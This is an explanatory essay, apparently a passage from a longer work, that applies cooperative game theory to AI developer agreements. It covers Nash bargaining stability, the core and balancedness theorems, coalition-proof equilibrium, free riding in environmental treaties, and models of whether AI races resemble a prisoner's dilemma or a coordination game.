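Free payments can also change whether the compromise is stable. In the three-developer example, the total payoff is largest when developers 1 and 2 choose option 3 and developer 3 chooses option 1. This gives them 4, 4 and 7, a total gain of 6 over the disagreement payoffs of 3 each. With payments, developer 3 would pay 1 to each of the others, and the Nash solution would be (5, 5, 5). Developers 1 and 2 would then have no reason to leave, because the joint gain of 4 they could secure by leaving equals their combined gain under this solution. Without payments, developer 3 has no efficient way to compensate the others, and the pair blocks the compromise.

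### When the Nash solution is safe

With two parties, the only groups that could leave are the individual parties. The Nash solution gives each party at least its disagreement payoff, so the solution is always stable if a party that leaves gets that payoff.

This condition can fail when the disagreement point is based on threats. In the two-player example of threats in Treutlein's report, the Nash solution based on the threat point gives player 1 a payoff of 2.5. Player 1 would leave if it expected player 2 to then pursue its own aims instead of carrying out the threat, because its expected payoff from leaving would be 3.

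The condition can also fail if each party expects to move first. Chakrabarti and colleagues give an example in which two players can share at most 1/4, but either could take the whole 1/4 by committing first and leaving the other to adapt, so no division can give both of them that much. Two AI developers would be in a similar position if each believed it could seize a lead and the other would then back down, although at least one of them would be wrong. It is easy to overlook who moves first in a definition. For example, *The w-value* (2025), a paper on pollution control, uses the name gamma for a version in which the leavers commit first and the others respond.

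With three or more parties, no group can block the Nash solution if no group smaller than the full coalition can secure more for each of its members than the disagreement point gives them. The Nash solution gives every party at least as much as the disagreement point, so a smaller group that can't improve on the disagreement point for all its members can't improve on the Nash solution for all of them either. The full coalition can't block because the Nash solution is efficient.

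Treutlein mentions this result for a disagreement point in the core. It is more useful to require only that no smaller group can improve on that point, because if the full coalition couldn't either, the parties would have nothing to gain from bargaining.

The result gives AI developers a quick check that doesn't require computing the Nash solution. They ask whether any group smaller than the whole would benefit from its own deal if there were no wider agreement. If no group would, the Nash solution is stable. If some group would, the Nash solution may still be stable, but the developers have to run the full test to find out. The three-developer example fails the quick check because developers 1 and 2 get only 3 each at the disagreement point but can secure 5 as a pair.

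### Deals that nobody enforces

One objection to the test is that the leavers might not keep their new deal. In the three-developer example, if developer 2 keeps its promise to choose option 2 and developer 1 goes back to option 1, developer 1 gets 5.5 and developer 2 gets 2.5. Developer 2 has the same incentive, and if both break the deal, each gets 3 again.

The same objection applies to the original compromise, which also requires developers 1 and 2 to do things that aren't in their immediate interest. It would be inconsistent to assume that the full agreement is binding but a side deal isn't, unless there is a reason for the difference. For example, a government might enforce a safety treaty while competition law prevented two of the companies from making a private pact.

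Game theorists have two main tests for agreements that nobody enforces. The stricter is strong equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1959. A set of actions is a strong equilibrium if no group can make all its members better off by changing their actions together while everyone else's stay the same. A group can be a single player or all the players, so no player can gain by defecting alone, and the outcome must be efficient.

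Few situations have a strong equilibrium. In the three-developer example, option 1 is always the best choice for each developer acting alone, so the only Nash equilibrium is for all three to choose it. But developers 1 and 2 would then do better if both switched to option 2, so there is no strong equilibrium. Chander and Tulkens prove that their pollution game has none either, for a similar reason.

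Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, explain the problem with such a strict test. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both defect could gain by agreeing to cooperate, so mutual defection isn't a strong equilibrium. But each would then gain by breaking the agreement. It seems odd to reject an outcome because of an agreement that the players would immediately break.

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) proposes a test for agreements among players who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. A group's departure from the agreement counts only if no smaller group of its members would then gain by a further departure that itself counts. A departure by a single player always counts, so a departure by two players counts only if neither would then gain by departing again alone. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group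 has a departure that counts and benefits all its members.

Under this test, the side deal between developers 1 and 2 doesn't count, because each would go back to option 1. The only coalition-proof outcome is for all three developers to choose option 1 and get 3 each. This fits Moreno and Wooders' general result that an outcome is coalition-proof if it is the only one left after repeatedly discarding options that are always worse than some alternative. The Nash compromise fails the test too, since developer 1 could gain by abandoning it alone.

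A coalition-proof agreement doesn't always exist. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, player 3 wins a penny from each of them. If the players choose independently, players 1 and 2 can upset every equilibrium by switching together. But there is a coalition-proof agreement if players 1 and 2 can both follow a coin toss that player 3 can't see, while player 3 chooses at random. Everyone then breaks even on average, and no group can improve on that. What a group can achieve therefore depends on how its members communicate, as well as on whether they can make binding promises. Even with shared signals, some games have no coalition-proof agreement.

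Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium assume that when a group leaves, the others carry on as before. Chander and Tulkens find this hard to justify, because the others would usually want to change course. Among AI developers, the assumption is reasonable if a group leaves secretly, until someone discovers it. If two companies openly left a pacing agreement, the others would probably reconsider their own restraint, so one of the assumptions used for the core about how the others respond would fit better.

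Companies that deal with one another repeatedly may be able to keep a bargain without outside enforcement. Suppose the three-developer example is repeated indefinitely, and any broken promise sends everyone back to option 1 for good. In the side deal, developer 1 gains 0.5 once by cheating and then loses 2 in every later round, so it will keep the deal if it values each round at least 20% as much as the one before. In the full compromise, with developers 1 and 2 sharing the effort equally, developer 1 gains about 0.83 once by cheating and then loses about 1.33 in every later round, which raises the threshold to 38%. Weak enforcement could therefore end the full agreement but not the side deal.

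## Finding out whether any stable division exists

Even if a group of developers would leave the Nash solution, there might be another division that no group would leave. In the three-developer example, developers 1 and 2 block the Nash solution of about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), but Treutlein notes that (5, 5, 3) is stable. Developers 1 and 2 get the 5 each that they could secure as a pair, and developer 3 gets the 3 it could secure alone.

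Sometimes, however, every division gives some group a reason to leave. Renegotiating the shares can't help then, so the developers would have to change what a group can gain by leaving or settle for a smaller agreement.

This happens in Vohra and Ray's variant of the close-pair example, in which the three developers can make 1 together and any two can make 0.8. To keep every pair from leaving, a division must give each pair at least 0.8 between them. Adding up the shares of the three pairs counts each developer twice and must give at least 2.4, so a stable division needs a total of at least 1.2, but the developers have only 1.

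Smaller agreements don't last here either. If two developers leave and share 0.8, at least one of them gets 0.4 or less. The third developer can offer that partner slightly more and still keep almost 0.4.

In the original example, only developers 1 and 2 could make 0.8, and many divisions were stable. The table shows what happens between these two cases, as developer 3 becomes a better partner for each of the others.

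| What developer 3 can make with either of the others | Smallest total that keeps every group from leaving | Stable divisions of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Many, including (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Many, including (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | Only (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | None |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | None |

If the developers are interchangeable and payoffs are transferable, the Nash solution is stable whenever any division is. If some unequal division were stable, swapping the developers' names would give other stable divisions. The average of all of them is the equal split, which is the Nash solution, and it would be stable too. So if some group would leave the Nash solution, the developers needn't look for another stable division.

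### The test for transferable payoffs

The problem can be hard to spot when the developers differ. *Stability in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) describes three parties who can make 8 together. Parties 1 and 2 can make 7, parties 1 and 3 can make 6, parties 2 and 3 can make 5, and a party alone makes nothing. The full agreement is the most productive arrangement, because the three make at most 7 if they split up. Yet no division of the 8 is stable. Each pair must receive at least what it could make on its own, and these requirements add up to 18. That sum counts each party twice, so a stable division would need a total of at least 9.

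The general test uses overlapping groups. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, explain it by imagining that each party divides its time among several groups. Each group operates for some share of the time, and every member must give it that share. A collection of groups is balanced if one can choose the shares so that each party uses all of its time. For example, the three pairs form a balanced collection because each party belongs to two of them and can give half its time to each.

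To apply the test, we multiply what each group can make by its share of the time and add up the results. The collections to check in Endriss's example are listed below.

| Balanced collection | Share of time for each group | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | 1 | 0 |
| Parties 1 and 2 together, party 3 alone | 1 | 7 |
| Parties 1 and 3 together, party 2 alone | 1 | 6 |
| Parties 2 and 3 together, party 1 alone | 1 | 5 |
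| All three pairs | 1/2 | 9 |

The game is balanced if none of these totals exceeds what everyone can make together. Here the last total is 9 and the three parties can make only 8, so the game is not balanced. Olga Bondareva proved in 1963 that, with transferable payoffs, a stable division exists if and only if the game is balanced. Shapley independently proved the same result in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

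A stable division requires balance because it gives each group's members at least what the group can make. If we weight each group by its share of the time, every party's payoff counts exactly once in total, so the weighted total of what the groups can make can't exceed what everyone makes together. The converse, that balance guarantees a stable division, comes from a standard result about linear programming, the method of finding the best value of a sum under a list of linear conditions. By this result, the smallest total that would satisfy every group equals the largest weighted total of any balanced collection.

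This gives two ways to run the test. One is to check only the balanced collections that contain no smaller balanced collection. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) reports that researchers have listed these collections for up to seven parties. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) describes the other way, which is to have a computer find the smallest total that satisfies every group and compare it with what everyone can make together. A computer can easily handle even the 1,022 groups that ten developers can form.

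The time-sharing is only a way of calculating, and real developers may be unable to split their time this way. If they could, and each pair made half as much in half the time, the three parties in Endriss's example could make 9 together and a stable division would exist. A game can therefore be unbalanced only if something hinders part-time cooperation. For example, a joint project might need a developer's whole research team, or two half-time projects might achieve less than one full-time project.

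### When the developers cannot pay one another

Vohra and Ray use a version of a puzzle about choosing roommates to show how stability can fail when parties cannot freely pay one another. In their example, each of three parties gets nothing alone, each pair can reach only one outcome, and all three together can choose one of three outcomes.

| Group | Possible payoffs |
|---|---|
| Parties 1 and 2 | Party 1 gets 3, party 2 gets 2 |
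| Parties 2 and 3 | Party 2 gets 3, party 3 gets 2 |
| Parties 1 and 3 | Party 1 gets 2, party 3 gets 3 |
| All three | (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) or (2, 1, 3) |

Party 1 prefers to pair with party 2, party 2 with party 3, and party 3 with party 1. If the three agree on (3, 2, 1), parties 2 and 3 can leave and get 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. In each of the other two outcomes, a pair can also do better by leaving.

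Herbert Scarf extended the idea of balance to such cases in *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967). He called a game balanced if, whenever every group in a balanced collection could secure a payoff vector for its own members, all the parties together can achieve that vector too. Scarf proved that a balanced game always has a stable division. Shapley gave another proof in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972). Both proofs use a step-by-step search to find the answer.

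In the roommate example, every pair can give both members at least 2, and the three pairs form a balanced collection. Scarf's condition therefore requires that the three roommates together can achieve (2, 2, 2). None of their three outcomes gives everyone 2, so the condition fails.

Now suppose the three parties can draw lots among their outcomes, with an equal chance of each. Each party's expected payoff is then 2, and the condition holds. The division (2, 2, 2) is stable because a pair that leaves can raise only one member's payoff above 2. But the parties have to commit before the draw, since some pair will want to leave once they know the result.

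*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) notes that passing Scarf's test is sufficient but not necessary for a stable division, so a game that fails it may still have one. Bludov and Musin report that Arkadi Predtetchinski and Jean-Jacques Herings later found a necessary and sufficient condition, which uses a more general notion of balance. Developers who can't pay one another and whose bargain fails Scarf's test would need to apply that condition or search for a stable division directly.

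### Why separate contributions guarantee a stable division

Treutlein used Scarf's theorem to prove that a stable division always exists if payoffs are additively separable, the parties can mix their options, and leavers expect the worst efficient response, in which outsiders contribute the least they would under any efficient plan. The result holds for any number of parties, however much their values differ.

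In the case where every pair can make 0.8, suppose that a developer who puts all its effort into working with one partner produces 0.2 for itself and 0.2 for the partner. Two developers who work together this way get 0.4 each. If all three developers instead split their effort evenly between their two partners, each gets 0.2 from its own work and 0.1 from each of the others, which is again 0.4. The total is then 1.2, exactly what a stable division needs. So if contributions were separate, the three developers could not be limited to a total of 1.

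The general proof uses the same averaging. Take any payoffs that each of the three pairs could secure for its members. Developer 1 would follow one plan with developer 2 and another with developer 3. In the joint agreement, it follows each plan half the time, and the other developers do the same with their two plans. For other balanced collections, each developer divides its time among its groups' plans according to each group's share. This is always possible because the shares of each developer's groups add up to 1 and the developers can mix their options.

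We still have to check that nobody gets less than the pairs could secure. Developer 2 spends half its time on its plan with developer 1, and during that time it contributes to developer 1 as a partner would. It spends the other half on its plan with developer 3, which leaves developer 1 out. When developers 1 and 3 worked out what they could secure as a pair, they assumed that developer 2 would contribute the least it would under any efficient plan. Developer 2's plan with developer 3 is efficient for those two, so under that plan developer 2 contributes at least that much to developer 1.

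The same holds for developer 3's contributions. Developer 1 therefore gets at least as much as it could in either pair, and the others do too, by the same reasoning. Scarf's condition holds, so a stable division exists.

This argument requires additive separability, which ensures that half of developer 2's effort is worth half as much to developer 1, whatever developer 3 is doing. The argument also depends on what the leavers expect. If they expected outsiders to be more helpful than the members of some efficient group would be, the averaged plan could fall short.

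### When two developers share an aim that hurts the third

Treutlein gives an example in which the averaged plan falls short because developers that leave expect the Nash response, where each outsider pursues its own aims. The table shows what each developer's action contributes to developers 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
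| Developer 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Developer 3 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Without a deal, everyone chooses option 1 and the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). Developer 3 does well because the others' separate projects happen to help it. Everyone would do better if developers 1 and 2 both chose option 3, which gives (6, 6, 17) and is also the Nash solution. But developers 1 and 2 can get 8 each by both choosing option 2, which serves an aim they share. Developer 3 then gets only 5.

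If developer 3 expects the others to go back to option 1 when it leaves, it won't accept less than 15. Treutlein concludes that a stable division would have to be at least (8, 8, 15). This is impossible, because developers 1 and 2 can both get 8 only if they both choose option 2.

The pair leaves only if both members gain, so giving one of them 8 and the other the 5 it could get alone might be enough to keep the pair together. That would take a total of 13, but if developer 3 gets 15, developers 1 and 2 can get at most about 12.67 between them, so no division is stable.

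Under the theorem's assumption, developer 3 has to allow for the others choosing option 2 if it leaves. It can then count on only 5 on its own, and developers 1 and 2 can't both get more than 8, so (8, 8, 5) is stable. But developer 3 gains nothing by joining, and it gets 10 less than it would if nobody cooperated. The theorem guarantees that a stable division exists, but not that it improves on having no agreement.

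Differences in values often leave room for trade, but the problem in this example arises because two developers share an aim whose pursuit harms the third. Two AI companies, for instance, might replace the separate safety tools they publish with a joint system that works only on their own models. A third company that relied on the separate tools would be worse off because of their cooperation, even if all three wanted AI to be safe.

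Treutlein's proof also gives a condition under which the averaging works with the Nash response, so that a stable division exists. Whenever some developers cooperate efficiently, each of them must be at least as useful to outsiders as it would be if it pursued only its own aims. Applying this to an AI agreement means checking whether a deal between some of the developers would leave the others worse off than no deal at all.

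Even when cooperation helps outsiders, there may be no stable division if members who leave expect the others to stay together. In a pollution example from Vohra and Ray, each of three identical countries benefits equally from every country's efforts and pays for its own, so payoffs are additively separable. Each country gets about 3.46 under full cooperation, but would get about 3.50 if it left and the other two kept cooperating. A stable division would have to give each country at least that much, or about 10.49 in total, and full cooperation produces only 10.39. If each country instead expected the other two to split up after it left, it would expect only about 2.67 from leaving, and the equal split would be stable.

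Treutlein regards the example with payoffs of (5, 5, 15) as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. Treutlein suggests instead using what each party could get alone if the others chose the efficient response that was worst for it, which here gives (5, 5, 5). The Nash solution calculated from this point is still unstable, although Treutlein presents the point as leading to a stable bargaining solution. The solution is (7, 7, 11), and developers 1 and 2 would leave to get 8 each. The new disagreement point ensures only that some stable division gives every party at least its disagreement payoff.

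### When one developer's effect depends on the others

Payoffs are additively separable only if a change in one party's action has the same effect on each payoff whatever the others do. Treutlein illustrates the condition with two moral views. Someone who wants to increase total well-being in the universe can add up what each civilisation contributes, but someone who cares about average well-being can't, because one civilisation's effect on the average depends on the rest. Treutlein says it is unclear what happens when some parties' values don't meet the condition.

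Treutlein doesn't discuss races between AI companies, but the condition implies that the theorem doesn't cover some of the most important ones. Suppose the risk of a shared catastrophe depends only on the most advanced system, and is 5% if all three developers go slowly and 25% if any of them goes fast. Developer 1 can cut the risk by 20 percentage points by slowing down if developers 2 and 3 are slow, but can't reduce it at all if developer 2 is fast, so no fixed contribution from developer 1 can describe both situations.

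The averaging argument fails for the same reason. A developer that goes slowly half the time doesn't provide half the safety if another developer goes fast during that time.

Some risks come closer to meeting the condition. If three systems each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 2.97%, almost the sum of the separate risks. The theorem might then be a reasonable approximation for developers who mainly want to avoid a disaster. Contributions to a shared testing fund might also be roughly additive. Competition for customers often isn't additive, because the sales one company loses to a rival's new product depend on what the other rivals already offer.

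A stable division may exist even in cases the theorem doesn't cover. *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (2022) restates a result that Scarf proved in 1971, which assumes that leavers expect the most damaging response possible. Under that assumption, a stable division exists if small changes in the parties' actions cause only small changes in payoffs, and if a mixture of two plans is always at least as good for each party as the worse of the two. *The existence of TU α-core in normal form games* (1999) gives a similar result for transferable payoffs, under somewhat stronger conditions.

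Scarf's conditions can hold when risk rises smoothly with the speed of the fastest developer, but not when the leader takes the whole market, because a tiny increase in speed can then decide who wins. Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee is weak because it depends on departing developers fearing the worst case.

Vohra and Ray's research race shows that stability can fail when payoffs aren't sums of separate contributions. Three identical firms compete for a prize worth 1, and a firm's chance of winning depends on how much research it does compared with its rivals. Firms that join forces do research more cheaply. For one level of this advantage, and if the firms don't mind waiting for the prize, Vohra and Ray's formula gives a pair about 0.72 after research costs when the third firm competes against it. A stable division would have to give every pair at least that much, which takes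 a total of about 1.08, more than the prize is worth. So no division passes the ordinary test, although an agreement among all three firms passes Vohra and Ray's own test.

### All-or-nothing agreements

Some agreements produce their whole benefit if enough parties join and nothing otherwise. Such an agreement has a stable division only if at least one party is indispensable, meaning that no group can succeed without it.

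Suppose the benefit is 1 and the other developers can succeed without developer 3. They will leave unless they already get the whole benefit, so developer 3 must get nothing. If the same is true of every developer, every developer must get nothing, which is impossible because the shares must add up to 1. If some developers are indispensable, any division of the benefit among them is stable, provided everyone else gets nothing.

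For example, suppose a safety standard succeeds if any three of five developers adopt it. No developer is indispensable, so no division of the benefit is stable. If the standard needs developer 1 and any two others, the only stable division gives everything to developer 1. If it needs all five, every division is stable, including very unequal ones.

*Links Are Not Enough* (Uchiyama, 2026) applied the rule to a model of trade agreements among 80 economies. In the model, a group succeeds if it can raise a measure of the agreements' consistency with one another to a chosen target. For targets up to 0.071, no economy is indispensable and no division of the gains is stable. Ukraine alone is indispensable for targets above 0.071 and up to 0.079. Ten economies are indispensable for a target of 0.29, but Germany and France are not among them. An economy tends to be indispensable if its trading partners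 belong to separate blocs and no agreement that includes it connects those blocs, so size is a poor guide to bargaining power.

More ambitious targets are therefore easier to stabilise in this model, because they make more parties indispensable. An AI agreement to prevent a shared catastrophe can be easier to stabilise for the same reason. If the danger depends on the most advanced system and any developer could build that system, the agreement protects nobody unless all of them take part. Each developer is then indispensable, and if they care only about avoiding the catastrophe, any division of the benefit is stable. In practice, a developer might profit from moving ahead while the others hold back, and might accept some risk of catastrophe to do so.

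## When one developer gains by leaving while the others hold back

A developer that leaves a safety agreement may keep much of its benefit. If the others keep funding safety tests that anyone can use, or keep delaying risky models, the leaver still gets some of the extra safety without helping to fund the tests or delaying its own models. Economists call this free riding. It can break an agreement even when every developer prefers that agreement to no deal.

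### A country that leaves a pollution agreement

In the pollution example from Vohra and Ray, each of three identical countries decides how much effort to put into cleaning up. Each country's payoff is the total effort of all three minus z³/3, where z is its own effort.

The marginal cost of effort is z². A country acting alone increases its effort until this cost equals 1, the marginal benefit to itself. Two countries acting together also count the benefit to each other, so they continue until z² = 2, and three continue until z² = 3.

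| What the countries do | Effort | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 1.732 each | 3.464 each |
| One leaves and the other two stay together | 1 for the leaver, 1.414 for each of the others | 3.495 for the leaver, 2.886 for each of the others |
| All three act alone | 1 each | 2.667 each |

A country that leaves cuts its own cost from 1.732 to 0.333, saving about 1.40. Total effort falls from 5.20 to 3.83, which lowers the country's benefit by about 1.37, so it gains 0.03 overall. If it could cut its effort secretly while the others kept theirs at 1.732, its payoff would be 4.13, a gain of 0.67. Most of that gain disappears because the other two cut back when they see it leave.

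The leaver keeps this gain only if the other two stay together, so whether the agreement holds depends on what the leaver expects them to do. Here it can expect them to stay together, since they get 2.886 each as a pair and only 2.667 each if they split up. Unlike in the cartel example, they would hurt themselves by carrying out a threat to split up.

Side payments can't satisfy all three countries at once, and Vohra and Ray show that this remains true when the countries differ in size or technical know-how. The amounts each country could get by being the only one to leave always add up to about 0.9% more than the three can produce together. A modest cost of leaving would close this gap.

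### Why treaties in these models stay small

In the early 1990s, economists began to ask how many countries would join an environmental treaty that nobody could force them to keep. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable groups exist but contain only a few of the countries concerned. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with two different models. He found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than no cooperation would.

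*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives a version simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose each country can cut its emissions by x more than it would if it considered only itself. In convenient units, the extra cut costs the country x²/2 and gives every other country a benefit of x. The m members of a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, which are m − 1 each. If a member leaves, it makes no extra cut, and the remaining members reduce theirs by 1 each.

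| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

A country is indifferent between staying in a group of three and leaving it, but prefers to leave any larger group. Making the cuts cheaper or more valuable multiplies the payoffs from staying and leaving by the same factor, so the limit stays at three. The limit does depend on how the cost rises with effort. In the pollution example, the cost rises with the cube of effort instead of the square, which makes a country leave a group of three.

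The limit of three is therefore not a general law. A later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998), found that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three for some problems to at least 200 for others.

Real treaties are often much larger than these models predict. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, although only 37 had committed to reducing emissions under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, from which Canada later withdrew. Harstad discusses several possible reasons why treaties are larger than predicted. A treaty that requires little of its members can attract more of them, in which case a large membership doesn't show that the treaty has overcome free riding. A country may also stay because it worries that others would leave if it did.

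The table illustrates this worry. Suppose a treaty has five members and one leaves. The remaining four wouldn't last, because each would get 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving. Once a second country leaves, the other three stay, and the first to leave ends up with 6, less than the 8 it got as a member. If countries look far enough ahead and leave only one at a time, a treaty of five can survive even though a treaty of four can't.

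Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this literature with the more optimistic view that all countries can form a stable group. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the other countries respond when one leaves. If one departure makes everyone else stop cooperating, a leaver in Harstad's model gets 0, and a treaty of any size is stable. The optimistic result depends on that collapse being believable, but the remaining members would usually do better by keeping a smaller treaty.

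A shared fund for AI safety research would resemble these treaties fairly closely if its results were open to everyone. With ten contributors, each might reason that the other nine would continue without it. An agreement to delay powerful models differs in at least two ways. First, outsiders can undo part of what the members achieve, for instance by taking the customers that members turn away and using the revenue to develop faster. Environmental economists call this leakage, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that it makes free riding more tempting. Second, a developer that races ahead may create the danger that the others were trying to prevent and be harmed by it too, which makes free riding less tempting.

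### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether a developer would accept that danger depends on how it compares with the rewards of getting ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this choice in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team decides once how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of finishing first. The risk of disaster varies with the teams' capabilities, their enmity towards one another and what they know.

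In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) tried to include more of the reasons for racing than earlier work had. They considered two countries that are both certain to pursue AI capable of replacing people at most important tasks. Each chooses a baseline speed or an accelerated one. The country that develops this AI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

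Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the country accelerates if this exceeds c. The table uses invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so accelerating alone is worth 16 before subtracting the shared cost.

| A country's situation | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline | 60 | 60 |
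| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| The other accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer the baseline to a race. When c is 30, each country wants to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or accelerating. This is a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

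*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the coordination game better describes the race. In its model, each of two sides either builds superintelligent AI or pauses, and nothing happens if both pause. A side gains W if it wins and loses W if the rival's AI wins, and both sides lose D in a catastrophe. Whoever builds the AI causes a catastrophe with probability q.

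If the other side pauses, building has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is better than pausing only if q is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% when it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side wants to build if it is confident that the other won't.

In both models, a small danger produces a prisoner's dilemma and a large one produces a coordination game, but cooperation means something different in each. In the LessWrong post, cooperation means that nobody builds the AI, so neither side can lose the race if both cooperate. How bad it would be to lose therefore doesn't affect the level of danger at which the game changes. In the RAND model, both countries continue to build at the baseline speed, and one of them still comes second. The worse it is to come second, the stronger the temptation to accelerate. Pacing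 is closer to the RAND model, since developers that slow down together are still competing.

It is also unclear which side of the line real developers are on. The post mentions that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. At exactly 10%, building alone is unattractive only to someone who considers a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader replied that powerful people might value winning more highly than that, because they could hope superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. Developers may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and another at 20%, and both consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the first would build even if it were sure the second would pause.

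Other writers are just as divided. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts from a one-time prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer.

An agreement needs a different kind of reassurance in a coordination game than in the pollution example. A country leaves the pollution agreement because it expects the others to keep cooperating, so the others could help hold the agreement together by credibly threatening to stop. In the coordination game, a developer leaves because it expects the others to race, so talk of the agreement collapsing could cause it to collapse.

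Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them succeeds. In each round, both countries earn some return from their progress, and p is the probability that neither succeeds. Restraint is easier to sustain when p is high and the baseline speed gives good returns in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating in the final round brings a country a net gain of 6. If each country keeps to one speed throughout, then with p at 0.9 the baseline has to earn at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone to sustain restraint. With p at 0.5, it has to earn at least 6 more. Such an agreement therefore becomes more fragile as the finish gets closer.

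### Racing and pacing when firms can respond

In the two-firm model from Fudenberg and Koh, each firm can see the other's progress and respond to it at any moment. A racing firm adds one unit of capability per unit of time, and a pausing firm adds nothing. The safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, where g is between 0 and 1. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur, is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold. It can then grow as that firm moves further past the threshold.

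Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, and each firm discounts future profits at a rate r. The firms care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

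Two firms that start level at the threshold can pace by advancing at speed g, which avoids all risk. For each unit of current profit, this is worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race instead, profits grow faster but may end at any time. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, racing is worth

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, one can replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

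Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the two firms' current capabilities and the threshold. They find three regions.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

In the lowest region, pacing fails because either firm can secure the racing payoff R by itself. A firm that races from the threshold never falls behind its rival, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. If R is larger than P, the firm gains by leaving however its rival responds.

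In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but they can still get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit. If it races from the start, it gets 0.345, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

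In the highest region, the danger is so great that a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race in all circumstances.

A numerical example connects these regions with the prisoner's dilemma. It uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, but keeps the hazard constant above the threshold. The boundaries between the regions are then 0.5 and 1. The table gives the value of each outcome per unit of initial profit.

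| Hazard | Both pace | A firm races while its rival keeps pacing | Both race | The game if each firm chose once and for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | Both firms prefer a race |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | Coordination game |

With a hazard of 0.9, the situation resembles the pollution example. A firm gains by leaving if the other continues to hold back, and loses if the other responds by racing. Unlike in the pollution example, the threat to respond is believable, because once one firm is racing permanently, the other does better by racing too. Firms that can watch each other and respond can therefore sustain pacing, even though they would face a prisoner's dilemma if they had to choose only once.

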